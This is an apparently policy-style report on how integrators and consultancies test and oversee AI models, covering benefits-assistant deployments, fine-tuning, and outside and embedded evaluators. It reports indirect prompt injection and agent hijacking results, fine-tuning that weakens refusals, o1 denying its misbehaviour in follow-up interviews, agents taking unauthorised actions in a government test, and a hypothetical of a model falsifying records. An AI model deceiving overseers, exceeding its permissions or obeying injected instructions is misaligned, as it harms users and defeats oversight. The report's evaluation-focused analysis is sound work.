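Agents that read emails, web pages or uploaded files are also vulnerable to indirect prompt injection, in which a stranger hides instructions in the text. The model receives these along with the client's instructions and may follow the stranger's instead. A benefits assistant, for example, might encounter hidden instructions in a letter that appears to come from a claimant.

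*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 such attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of model matters a good deal here.

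The competitors could read the agent's conversation beforehand and knew which action to target. Real attackers rarely have that advantage, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on a single attempt's chance of success. But a real attacker can try repeatedly. At 0.5% per attempt, 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *INFUSE* (2026), which used different attacks and no added defences, found higher rates: 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to its AI judge, and 15.4% according to a rule-based check.

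An integrator cannot fix this weakness in the model, but it can limit the damage from a successful attack. An assistant that reads claimants' letters does not also need the power to change their bank details. If it must do both, a caseworker could approve each change after seeing the account number and its source. The integrator also needs the developer to provide recent attack results for the model in use and to warn it when someone discovers a new kind of attack.

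### Training the model further

Some integrators fine-tune a model on the client's own examples so that it learns a house style or a specialised task. This changes the model itself, which can change the integrator's legal position. The main safety concern is that fine-tuning can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the examples contain nothing harmful.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight open models on ordinary data to produce 138 new versions. The data covered general instructions, programming, school mathematics and medical exam questions. They then gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the versions, the rate of compliance with these requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% before the training.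 After training on general or programming instructions, it complied with 34% to 59% when the researchers adjusted only a small set of added weights, and with 53% to 84% when they adjusted all the weights.

The effect on refusals depended on the kind of training data. Mathematics and medical questions mostly left refusals intact, although mathematics weakened them by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Training runs that used the same model and data but different random settings ended up as much as 26 points apart. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had also found surprising variation after trivial changes to the training setup. An integrator therefore needs to test the exact version it will deliver, because a good result for a near-identical one is weak evidence.

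Cao and colleagues also looked inside the models to see why refusals weakened. For each original model, they fitted a probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal numbers to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied the probe unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked as well as before, even in a version that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer began, however, the separation between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk, typically to 38% of its original size in versions with weakened refusals and to 87% in the others.

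The information that a request is harmful thus survives the training but has less effect on the answer. A probe cannot prove that the model uses the information the probe detects, but the close match with refusal rates makes this explanation plausible. This suggests that a repair should target refusal, since the model does not have to relearn which requests are harmful. An integrator can also put a separate filter in front of the model that does not depend on the model's refusals.

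Training a model for a specialised field carries the same risk. On a Japanese test of medical safety, *JMedEthicBench* (2026) found that medical versions of two Qwen3 models scored about 20% and 24% lower than the originals. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), three families of medical models became less safe, but a fourth, UltraMedical, consistently became safer. It is evidently possible to train a medical model without making it less safe, provided that someone designs and tests for safety.

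Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Integrators can fine-tune a closed model only if the developer or a cloud company offers the service, and access is shrinking. OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers won't be able to start new training from 6 January 2027. Microsoft extended training on two older OpenAI models for its current customers (davevoutila, 2026, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*). Integrators that want to fine-tune will probably turn more often to open models, and will have to do more of the safety testing themselves. If a developer does offer fine-tuning, integrators need to know which safety tests the developer repeats on the fine-tuned model.

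### Testing the client's system

Some consultancies also test the model on its own, but those tests cannot replace tests of the client's system. For the benefits assistant, the integrator would need test cases covering ordinary claims, unusual households, missing guidance, attempts at misuse, and users who ask for someone else's records. It would have to agree with the agency beforehand on what counts as a failure. It would also need the developer's advice on how much the model's answers vary, since the system can pass a test once and fail the same test the next time.

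If the assistant passes 300 such tests without a failure, the agency can be 95% confident only that its true failure rate is below about 1%. At a 1% failure rate, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make it smaller. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests. If the assistant handles 40,000 requests a month, a 1% failure rate would mean 400 monthly failures. The agency would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to lower the limit to 0.1%.

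The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real requests. If the integrator wrote 30 questions and reworded each one ten times, the agency might learn little more from the 300 results than from 30, and the limit would be closer to 10%. Claimants will ask things that nobody on the project thought of.

Agents are even harder to test fully. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take, and that testing many-step behaviour costs much more than testing single answers. Most organisations could not afford thorough testing. The paper therefore argues that people should supervise agents while they work.

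### Human review

The integrator and the client decide which cases a person checks, what that person sees, and whether the check comes before or after the action. An invented example shows how much can depend on the reviewer. Suppose the benefits assistant retrieves the right guidance 97% of the time, gives the right answer 98% of the time and takes the right action 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the share of cases that are right throughout is

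0.97 × 0.98 × 0.99 ≈ 0.941, or 94.1%.

The other 5.9% contain at least one error. If caseworkers catch 80% of those, about 1.2% of all cases are still wrong, or roughly 470 out of 40,000 a month.

Whether the three steps err independently matters much less than how many errors the caseworker catches. If the steps' errors never fell in the same case, 94% of cases would be right throughout. If they overlapped as much as possible, the figure would be 97%. The caseworker's catch rate depends on the kind of error. When the assistant retrieves an old page on income limits, it may quote the page accurately and cite it, so a caseworker who compares the answer with the cited page will find that they match. If she catches 40% of errors instead of 80%, about 3.5% of cases stay wrong, or some 1,400 a month.

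Errors can also cluster in particular groups of people. The same outdated page causes errors for everyone it applies to, so most of the wrong decisions might fall on, for example, claimants with part-time jobs, while the overall error rate looks acceptable. The agency would need to break its results down by type of claimant to detect this.

In longer tasks, an early mistake can affect every later step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something the agents had seen or written contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the contradiction. A language model did the labelling. The sample contained only failures, so the study cannot show how often agents fail, but it suggests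 that later steps are a poor check on earlier ones.

People also have trouble with plausible errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 participants to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, faulty in a way that made a check fail, or faulty in a way that passed the checks. Participants readily spotted the faults that made a check fail, but they often missed the others while feeling highly confident, partly because they ran general checks that could not have exposed them. The 80% in the benefits example may therefore be optimistic for errors that look right.

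Workload makes review harder. Checking 40,000 cases a month at three minutes each would take 2,000 hours, the work of about 12 full-time staff. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers who face a stream of approval requests begin to grant them by reflex, and may eventually lose the skill to judge the work.

An integrator can make the caseworker's job more manageable by sending her fewer cases and showing her the evidence she needs, such as the date of the guidance and the claimant details that the system used. It could also mix in some cases with known errors to measure how many she catches. Developers could help by telling integrators which mistakes their models tend to make confidently, so that reviewers know where to look.

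### Monitoring and retesting

The integrator decides what the running system records and what triggers an alert, and agrees with the client on who responds. An alert is of little use if nobody can act on it. In 31% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In the others, the fault often lay in a plan that the agent would have followed again.

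Developers also retire old models, which forces clients to move to new ones, so the most useful information a developer can give them is the retirement date. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless a safety or legal concern requires it to move faster. It announced in June that it will shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for its publicly released models, according to its *Model deprecations*. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it withdrew the model on 30 November, about 14 months after release. At that rate, a benefits assistant meant to last five years would need its model replaced about four times.

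An agency that bought access through a cloud company may have a different retirement date for its model. Amazon sets its own dates for Claude on Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version it manages. Anthropic emails its direct customers about retirements but tells cloud customers to check the dates themselves. Unless the contract assigns this check, the agency and its integrator could each assume that the other is doing it.

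Both developers advise customers to test a replacement model before they switch. *AI Assurance* (2026) goes further and argues for treating a change of model as a full software release. A single question may pass through separate model calls for a safety check, a search and a final answer, and each call needs retesting. The new model may also interpret the standing instructions differently.

The practical way to check whether a change has made the system worse is to keep a fixed set of test cases. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building the set from the client's main tasks and from past failures. The integrator would rerun it after any change to the model, the instructions, the search method or a large part of the documents. The wording of the answers may change, but new factual errors, weaker refusals and leaks of private data should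 not appear.

*RADE* (2026) offers a simple way to find the cases that need attention. It sorts each result into an outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a person, and measures the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions:

*D* = Pr[*g*ₜ(*x*) ≠ *g*ₜ₊₁(*x*)]

Here *g*ₜ(*x*) is the outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*. If 12 of 300 test cases change, *D* is 4%, and somebody should read those 12, some of which may be improvements. *D* would not detect an assistant that still answered confidently but now gave the wrong income limit, so the integrator also has to score the answers for accuracy.

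An average score can hide a failure that matters to the client. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes setting a separate threshold for each kind of risk and blocking an update that misses any of them. In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, code for logins and databases mostly stayed reliable from one model to the next, but several newer models broke strict rules on data format. A program that relied on that format could have stopped working even though the newer model was better overall.

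Some changes come without notice. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's account of three faults in August 2025, one of which sent up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests to the wrong place. Customers saw no change of version. In a trial by Chishti and colleagues, a database function from the same model passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The cause could have been an unannounced change or ordinary randomness, and an outsider has no good way to tell which. An integrator can guard against this by running a small part of the test set every day.

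All of this takes money and staff after launch, when many integrators have moved on to other clients. The agency needs to own the test cases and have someone who can run them. If it had built its assistant on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and its consultants had left in the summer, it would have had two months to find people who could test the replacement.

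## What do consultancies contribute to testing the models themselves?

A developer tests a new model before it reaches an integrator, and often asks outsiders to test it too. The testers check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people supervising it, and how easily a user can get around its safeguards. An agency choosing a model for its benefits assistant could not run these tests itself, so it has to rely on other people's results.

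Consultancies do some testing of the models themselves. The publicly documented examples are mostly biological tests that Deloitte and Faculty helped Anthropic design, run or grade. For most other risks, the outside testers that developers name are nonprofits, small specialist firms and government institutes.

### How an outside test runs

The developer and the tester first agree on what the test is for. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes several kinds of assignment. An outside laboratory may apply its own methods to one capability, such as hacking. Experts may try the model on tasks from their field and report how much it helped. Outsiders may review the developer's methods. They did this for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss because few of them had the computing resources to repeat the tests. That review took several weeks, and OpenAI published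 its reasons for rejecting some of the recommendations.

OpenAI treats red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, as a separate activity. Its white paper, *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists three decisions for the organisers: whom to invite, how much access to give them and what guidance to write. The choice of people matters because a team of security engineers is unlikely to notice bad medical advice.

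The testers then sign a confidentiality agreement and receive access, usually to a snapshot, a copy of the model saved during development. For o1, which OpenAI released in December 2024, red teamers used a series of snapshots from October to early December. OpenAI (2024) reported their results in the model's system card, a developer's description of its safety tests.

Testing a pre-release version of a model leaves time for repairs, but the released model may behave differently. The blogger thezvi, in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, complained that much of the testing described in the card was not done on the released model. The card partly supports this. The nonprofit METR had evaluated an earlier version, and OpenAI ran its check for deceptive answers on the output of a predecessor, o1-preview.

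Slow tests are especially likely to be run on an old version of a model. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic ran its trials with human participants on an earlier snapshot. It then compared the two versions' scores on automated tests and concluded that their dangerous capabilities were similar. The comparison is sensible, but it covers only the abilities that the automated tests measure.

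A good test also needs a comparison, such as a group of people working without the model, and a decision in advance about which result would be worrying. After the testers report their findings, the developer can fix the faults and the testers can test again. Without a retest, nobody outside the company knows whether the fixes worked. The results are published last, usually as a summary in the system card and sometimes as a separate report by the tester.

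### What each level of access allows a tester to conclude

If a public chatbot gives a tester no useful help with a dangerous experiment, the model may lack the knowledge or may be refusing to share it. To find out which, the tester needs a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request, including harmful ones.

| What the tester receives | What the tester can find out | What remains uncertain |
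|---|---|---|
| The public product | What an ordinary user can get from it now | Whether a harmless answer reflects ignorance or refusal |
| A snapshot before release | Faults that the developer still has time to repair | Whether the released version behaves the same way |
| A helpful-only version | How much the model could help someone who had got past its safeguards | How hard it is to get past them |
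| The model's written reasoning | Signs that it hid a goal or underperformed on purpose | Whether the writing faithfully reflects how it reached its answer |
| Details of the safeguards, with some switched off | Which safeguard fails, and how | Whether an attacker without this help would find the fault |
| The developer's methods and results | Whether its conclusions follow from its evidence | What a new test would have found |

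An embedded evaluator, with access close to an employee's, can see more than any of these testers.

Limited access weakened the tests of o1. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, could not read the model's reasoning and had to ask the model for summaries of it. Those summaries were weak evidence of what o1 had been doing, because it denied its misbehaviour or invented an explanation in 99% of the follow-up interviews. By the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI was letting several outside organisations read the reasoning directly.

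Evaluators still need skill and time when they have better access. METR estimated that about 70% of o1's failures on METR's tasks were probably spurious, including some where the model misused the tools it was given. METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. A developer that withholds such details can make its model look less capable, and therefore less dangerous, than it is.

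### Deloitte's biological tests

Deloitte acquired much of its expertise in this field from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity firm with experience in AI. Deloitte (2024) announced in April of that year that it had bought nearly all of Gryphon's assets and that Gryphon's team would join Deloitte.

A year later, Deloitte played a large part in testing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The most informative test was an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

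The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic measured uplift as the ratio of the scores:

uplift = average score with the model ÷ average score without it

The uplift was 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to that limit to rule out the need for stricter safeguards. All the participants' plans contained critical failures.

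Anthropic had good reason to be cautious about a result just under the limit, because scores from groups this small are imprecise. If the control group had averaged 20%, Opus 4's uplift would have been 3.15. The trial could reassure Anthropic or leave it in doubt, but it could not have shown a significant added risk as Anthropic had defined it. With a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4, which is below the upper limit.

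Deloitte's staff also questioned Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 for three days, using standard and helpful-only versions. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process and that Sonnet 4 made less difference. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers. Deloitte had also written 33 questions about biological weapons, and Anthropic would have been concerned if a model had matched or beaten experts on 27 of them. Each model beat the experts on 17. Anthropic put little weight on this result because the human grading was unreliable.

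The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported a trial of this kind.

For Claude Opus 4.6, Deloitte designed both a harder trial and its rubric. Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Fewer failures indicated a more dangerous model. Anthropic had originally set its threshold for concern at an average below 4.5 failures, but after consulting experts it lowered the figure to 1.8, which made the threshold harder to trigger. The group using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, which would not have triggered either threshold.

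That figure is hard to compare with those for earlier models because the groups had different amounts of time. Groups using Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 failures, the Opus 4.6 groups had three days, and the Opus 4.5 groups had four days and averaged 5.6. Average failures fell with each extra day, so the time allowed could account for much of the difference between the models.

Deloitte's work also appears in Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Deloitte helped SecureBio and Signature Science develop two long virology tasks for AI agents. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Opus 4 had already scored 0.83 on one of the tasks in 2025, so they now add little to what Anthropic knows. Anthropic names other partners, including Frontier Design Group and Dyno Therapeutics, for its newer biological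 tests. It ran most of the evaluations itself.

### Faculty's tests and tools

Faculty's work for OpenAI is harder to assess, despite Sam Altman's endorsement. OpenAI listed Faculty among the organisations that red-teamed o1. The section on outside testing in o1's system card describes results from Apollo, METR and the security firm Gray Swan, but none from Faculty. Readers can't tell what Faculty looked for, how long it spent or whether it found anything.

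The British government has also paid Faculty for safety research. Contracts Finder (2024), the government's register of contracts, records a £298,630 contract with the AI Safety Institute, now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Between November 2024 and March 2025, Faculty was to map ways to attack selected closed AI systems, along with the systems' safeguards. The institute wanted to use the findings in its own models of how people might abuse such systems.

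Anthropic has published more about Faculty's part in its tests. Faculty helped it create six tasks that required a model to analyse biological data with specialist software, and Faculty's experts read the records of the model's attempts. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that the Claude models it tested were clearly below the level of concern on four of the six. It also found that a model could do well on some tasks by finding an answer in the scientific literature, although the tasks were meant to measure how well it could work one out.

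By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had passed the lower threshold on all six. The thresholds were for "ruling out" a dangerous ability, so passing them meant the model needed other tests but did not prove it was dangerous. Faculty's tasks were useful for less than a year after their first published results, and do not appear among the biological evaluations in the September 2026 card. A consultancy that builds such tests therefore has to keep replacing them with harder ones.

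Faculty has also tried to make red teaming faster. Clarke (2026), its head of AI safety and security, notes in *Beyond manual red teaming* that experts sometimes get as little as ten hours to examine a whole field of misuse. Faculty and SecureBio built a tool called ARES that writes opening questions, plays the attacker in a long conversation and scores the results. It then uses the highest-scoring conversations to generate new questions. An expert can take over any conversation that looks promising.

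Seven SecureBio biologists tested two open models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B, using both ARES and an ordinary chat window. They held a median of five conversations per session with the chat window and generated hundreds over their sessions with ARES. If one conversation in 50 went badly wrong, a tester would have about a 10% chance of seeing it happen in five conversations and a 98% chance in 200.

The biologists' risk scores were generally higher when they used ARES, most consistently for the models' willingness to help. Clarke acknowledges that the sample was small and that the set-up might have affected the scores. The biologists had mixed views of the automatic scoring, and preferred to work by hand when a question required subtle judgement. Faculty has not yet established how well ARES works on models with strong safeguards, the kind that most clients of a large consultancy would use.

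### What government testers found with more access

Government institutes have had more time with some models and more access to the safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how, from May 2025, UK AISI tested the company's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only models, unreleased versions of its safeguards and the reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off some protections, including the system that bans suspicious accounts.

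The two teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its software, its enforcement and the training of its filters. UK AISI then tested the new versions. By the end, it needed sophisticated techniques to find a general way past the safeguards, and its attempts set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one.

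The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two security faults that at first seemed useless to an attacker. Its staff combined them with a method of hijacking the agent to build an attack that worked about half the time and could have given an intruder control of the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day.

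These accounts come from OpenAI, which had reason to present the collaborations as successful, but they still describe specific faults and repairs. Anthropic's accounts of Deloitte's work report measurements of successive models and do not describe a cycle of repair and retest. This is partly because Deloitte was measuring what the models could do, whereas the institutes were attacking the safeguards. A measurement of ability shows a developer how strong its safeguards need to be but does not identify a fault to repair.

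Government testers don't always get months to test a model, either. CAISI had one week with Claude Opus 4.6. But governments have some knowledge that no developer has access to. The US nuclear security agency tests Claude for nuclear risks and, to protect the agency's secrets, gives Anthropic only summary results and guidance. A consultancy can employ former officials, but it can't use classified information in a test without the government's permission.

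### Payment and publication

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. That rule prevents the most obvious abuse, paying for a good result, although a firm might still hope for further work from OpenAI.

OpenAI also reviews and approves what its assessors publish, which it says is to protect confidential information and check the facts. One contract excerpt it has released allows the tester to use its results for non-commercial research or education if OpenAI approves the publication in writing. The excerpt does not limit OpenAI's grounds for refusing. Another excerpt allows researchers to publish non-commercial work without approval if the results come from a version that the public can use. Under that exception, a tester could repeat some experiments after release and publish the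 results without approval, but would still need approval to publish results from a helpful-only model, which the public cannot use.

The ban on commercial use probably matters more to a consultancy than to a nonprofit like METR, which exists to produce research and publishes reports as part of that work. A consultancy that published a similar report would also be advertising its services, and its lawyers might reasonably question whether the contract allowed that.

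METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular have all published reports on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI reviewed before publication. UK AISI also publishes under its own name, and has described its tests of Anthropic's models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. In 2026 it disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its own tests. Deloitte's findings, by contrast, have reached the public mainly through Anthropic's system cards. Anthropic chose what to include, and readers cannot compare its summary with Deloitte's full report.

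Developers do not always name their outside testers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed METR, Apollo, Pattern Labs and the two government institutes among its testers, while another developer said it had used outside organisations but preferred not to identify them. Consultancies may therefore do more of this work than the public record shows.

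### What consultancies add, and what they lack

Consultancies can supply people quickly. UK AISI's contract with Faculty shows that even a specialist government institute sometimes needs to buy help. Faculty's job advertisement *Associate (Safety)* describes a firm with more than 500 employees and over 350 past and present customers. Most employees presumably do not test models, but the firm can draw on engineers, data scientists and project managers whom a small nonprofit would have to recruit.

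A large firm can also buy an entire specialist team, as Deloitte did with Gryphon. This doesn't necessarily increase the supply of expertise, since Gryphon's scientists could have tested models without Deloitte. The acquisition may give them steadier funding and more support, but it also means their employer sells many other services.

The consultancies' greatest advantage ought to be their experience of real deployments. A firm that has built systems for hospitals and welfare agencies will have seen how staff phrase their requests, which documents contradict each other and which errors go unnoticed. It could use that knowledge to design tests for a model before any client depends on it. Faculty seems to see the connection, because the advertised job includes both model evaluations and related projects for government customers.

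The published tests make little use of this deployment experience. They concern viruses and biological weapons and depend on scientific knowledge that SecureBio, a nonprofit, also has. In the ARES trial, the biologists all came from SecureBio, while Faculty contributed engineering. Developers may be using consultancies' knowledge of deployment in private, but no system card described here reports a test based on it.

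Faculty sells tests of a client's own system separately. Its entry in the British government's supplier catalogue, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety*, offers public bodies assessment, implementation and red teaming as a single service.

Secrecy about biological weapons is often justified, and Anthropic withholds some of its thresholds and results for that reason. But its system cards still report which version Deloitte tested, for how long, with which safeguards removed, and what scores it gave. OpenAI could have published the same facts about Faculty's work on o1 without helping anyone misuse the model.

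## Can a firm that sells deployments evaluate the developer independently?

Deloitte and Faculty tested Anthropic's models from outside the company, and the public saw their results mainly through Anthropic's own system cards. In September 2026 Anthropic invited Accenture to work inside the company as an embedded evaluator. Accenture also earns money by building systems with Anthropic's models. It may well evaluate them honestly and find real faults. But if it reports that a model is safe, people outside need some reason to believe it would have said so if the model were unsafe, and the terms known so far give them little.

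### The agreement of 18 September 2026

Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI shortly afterwards, on 12 September. Six days later, Anthropic announced the first agreement in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Faculty, which Accenture now owns, leads the work. Faculty became OpenAI's first integration partner in 2023 and is now examining one of OpenAI's main rivals. Its staff will evaluate and red-team models, test safeguards and carry out alignment assessments, which look for signs that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

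Anthropic describes an embedded evaluator's access as comparable to an employee's. Evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and releases it, and talk directly to staff. Most outside testers see only a finished or nearly finished model, so they can't tell whether the company ignored a warning during development. An embedded evaluator might be able to tell, and could also check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic says it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

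Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) called these sums commitments, but "expect" is less binding. Capacity could mean salaries, training, computing power or new tools, so the figure is a poor guide to what Accenture will receive.

Anthropic will pay for the work directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic deserves credit for admitting this, but the admission doesn't change Accenture's incentives.

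Anthropic also acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that the companies were still working out many details. For the public, the rules on reporting matter more than the budget, because an evaluator who has full access but can't publish anything is of little more use to outsiders than another employee.

Accenture does a good deal of other business with Anthropic. It planned to train about 30,000 staff for its Claude practice, and it has Anthropic's largest deployment of Claude Code. Reuters reported that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the evaluation agreement. Investors evidently thought the agreement was valuable to Accenture, whether for the evaluation work itself or for a closer relationship with Anthropic.

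Little has emerged about Accenture's role since then. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed Accenture and SecureBio as evaluators it was working with, and mentioned early discussions with several other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. Most of the detail was about another evaluator, METR. Accenture does not appear to have published any findings by early December, which isn't surprising after less than three months.

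### What other evaluators asked for

On the day of the Accenture announcement, a group of research organisations published an open letter on the same subject, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026). More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The signatories want every frontier developer to embed several evaluation organisations, give them the same access as highly privileged employees, and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff.

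The signatories also want evaluators to publish their findings and evidence, with only time-limited redactions to protect things like trade secrets, privacy and security. They want evaluators to be able to speak directly to the company's board. They also call for protection from retaliation, including guaranteed funding after an unflattering report.

The independence condition matters most for Accenture. An evaluator should not belong to a frontier developer, take payment that depends on its findings, or have "other significant commercial business" with the developer. The letter does not mention Accenture or define "significant", and the signatories may have agreed on the wording before they knew of the deal. Accenture's work with Claude could be a small part of its annual revenue of around $70 billion, but it would be odd to call such a large practice insignificant.

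Under Anthropic's own criteria, set out in October, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture could probably pass a test of dependence, because it would easily survive losing Anthropic's business. It would probably fail the Forum's test, which is whether the evaluator has other business to lose. That test seems a better guide to the pressure on an evaluator, because large firms work hard to keep profitable accounts, including many they could survive losing.

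Some of the signatories have an interest in this condition too. They include employees of METR, SecureBio and the research organisation Transluce, although everyone signed in a personal capacity. All three organisations do evaluation work, and there would be more work for such groups if developers stopped hiring consultancies as evaluators. That is a reason to examine the condition carefully, but financial regulators adopted a similar rule long before AI evaluators existed.

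The Forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun to use. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes several of its clauses, including one that bars the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator and another that requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. These clauses are weaker than the letter, because an evaluator can satisfy a disclosure rule by describing a conflict and keeping it. Disclosure would still help in Accenture's case. If the firm published its yearly revenue from Claude projects, readers could judge how much it had at stake.

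### The case for an evaluator that deploys

The case for Accenture rests on its work with clients. Anthropic argues that Accenture's understanding of how businesses use AI informs its approach to safety, and that Accenture will bring this perspective to the evaluations. *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* (Kelly, 2026) quotes the same argument.

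There is a strong case for having a firm that sells deployments evaluate the developer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, warned at a conference in October that an evaluator who tests only the model may miss the effect of the software around it. Accenture's engineers have experience building such software.

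For example, if several clients had asked for an agent that closes benefit cases quickly and can edit claimants' files, those engineers might suggest testing whether Claude falsifies a record to meet its target. Accenture can also supply more people than most nonprofits can, which matters if several developers are to have evaluators in their offices all year.

Accenture also has a selfish reason to look for faults. If Claude fails in a system that Accenture built, the client will complain to Accenture. This incentive works well for faults that would show up in a client's project, but it is much weaker for others, such as a model that misbehaves only inside Anthropic or a safety commitment that Anthropic quietly drops. Clients would be unlikely to notice those or blame Accenture for them.

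But Anthropic could use Accenture's experience without asking it to judge the results. Accenture could propose realistic tests and supply anonymised records of failures, and an organisation that doesn't sell Claude could run the tests and write the conclusions. The tasks in the agreement, especially alignment assessments, also require research skills that have little to do with deployment.

Separating Faculty's evaluators from Accenture's sales staff would also help. Account managers could not easily pressure the evaluators if they had separate managers and bonuses that did not depend on sales of Claude. But the same executives and shareholders would still gain from both the evaluations and the sales.

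### What METR can publish about Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit, is a useful comparison because it assessed Anthropic's models on restrictive terms in September and on much better ones by October. METR (2026) describes its unpaid, pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. METR could run tests through Anthropic's programming interface for ten business days, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary before METR approved the final text.

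Six weeks later, six METR employees had Anthropic laptops, desks in its offices and much the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes but can still remove certain kinds of information. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives customers' data, legally privileged material and the design of the models as examples. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they are justified. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what belongs in a protected category, so METR can object to a redaction but cannot overrule it.

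The limits of this kind of arrangement became clear within three weeks. On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

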